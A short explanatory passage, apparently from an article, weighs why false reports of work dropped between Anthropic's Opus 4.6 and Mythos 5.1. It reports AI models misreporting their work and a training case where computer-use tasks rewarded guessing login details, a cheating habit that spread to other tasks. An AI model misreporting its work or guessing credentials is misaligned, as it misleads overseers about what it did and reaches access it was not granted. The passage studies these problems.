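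The fall in false reports from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 therefore has several possible causes. Anthropic may have added examples of honest reports or penalized dishonest ones. The newer model may also fail less often and so have fewer failures to misreport. Changes to the training tasks could also matter. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that the habit spread to other tasks. It then removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training runs because they encouraged or allowed cheating. A later model might report its work more honestly because it had less practice at cheating, even if the developer hadn't added any corrections to its data.
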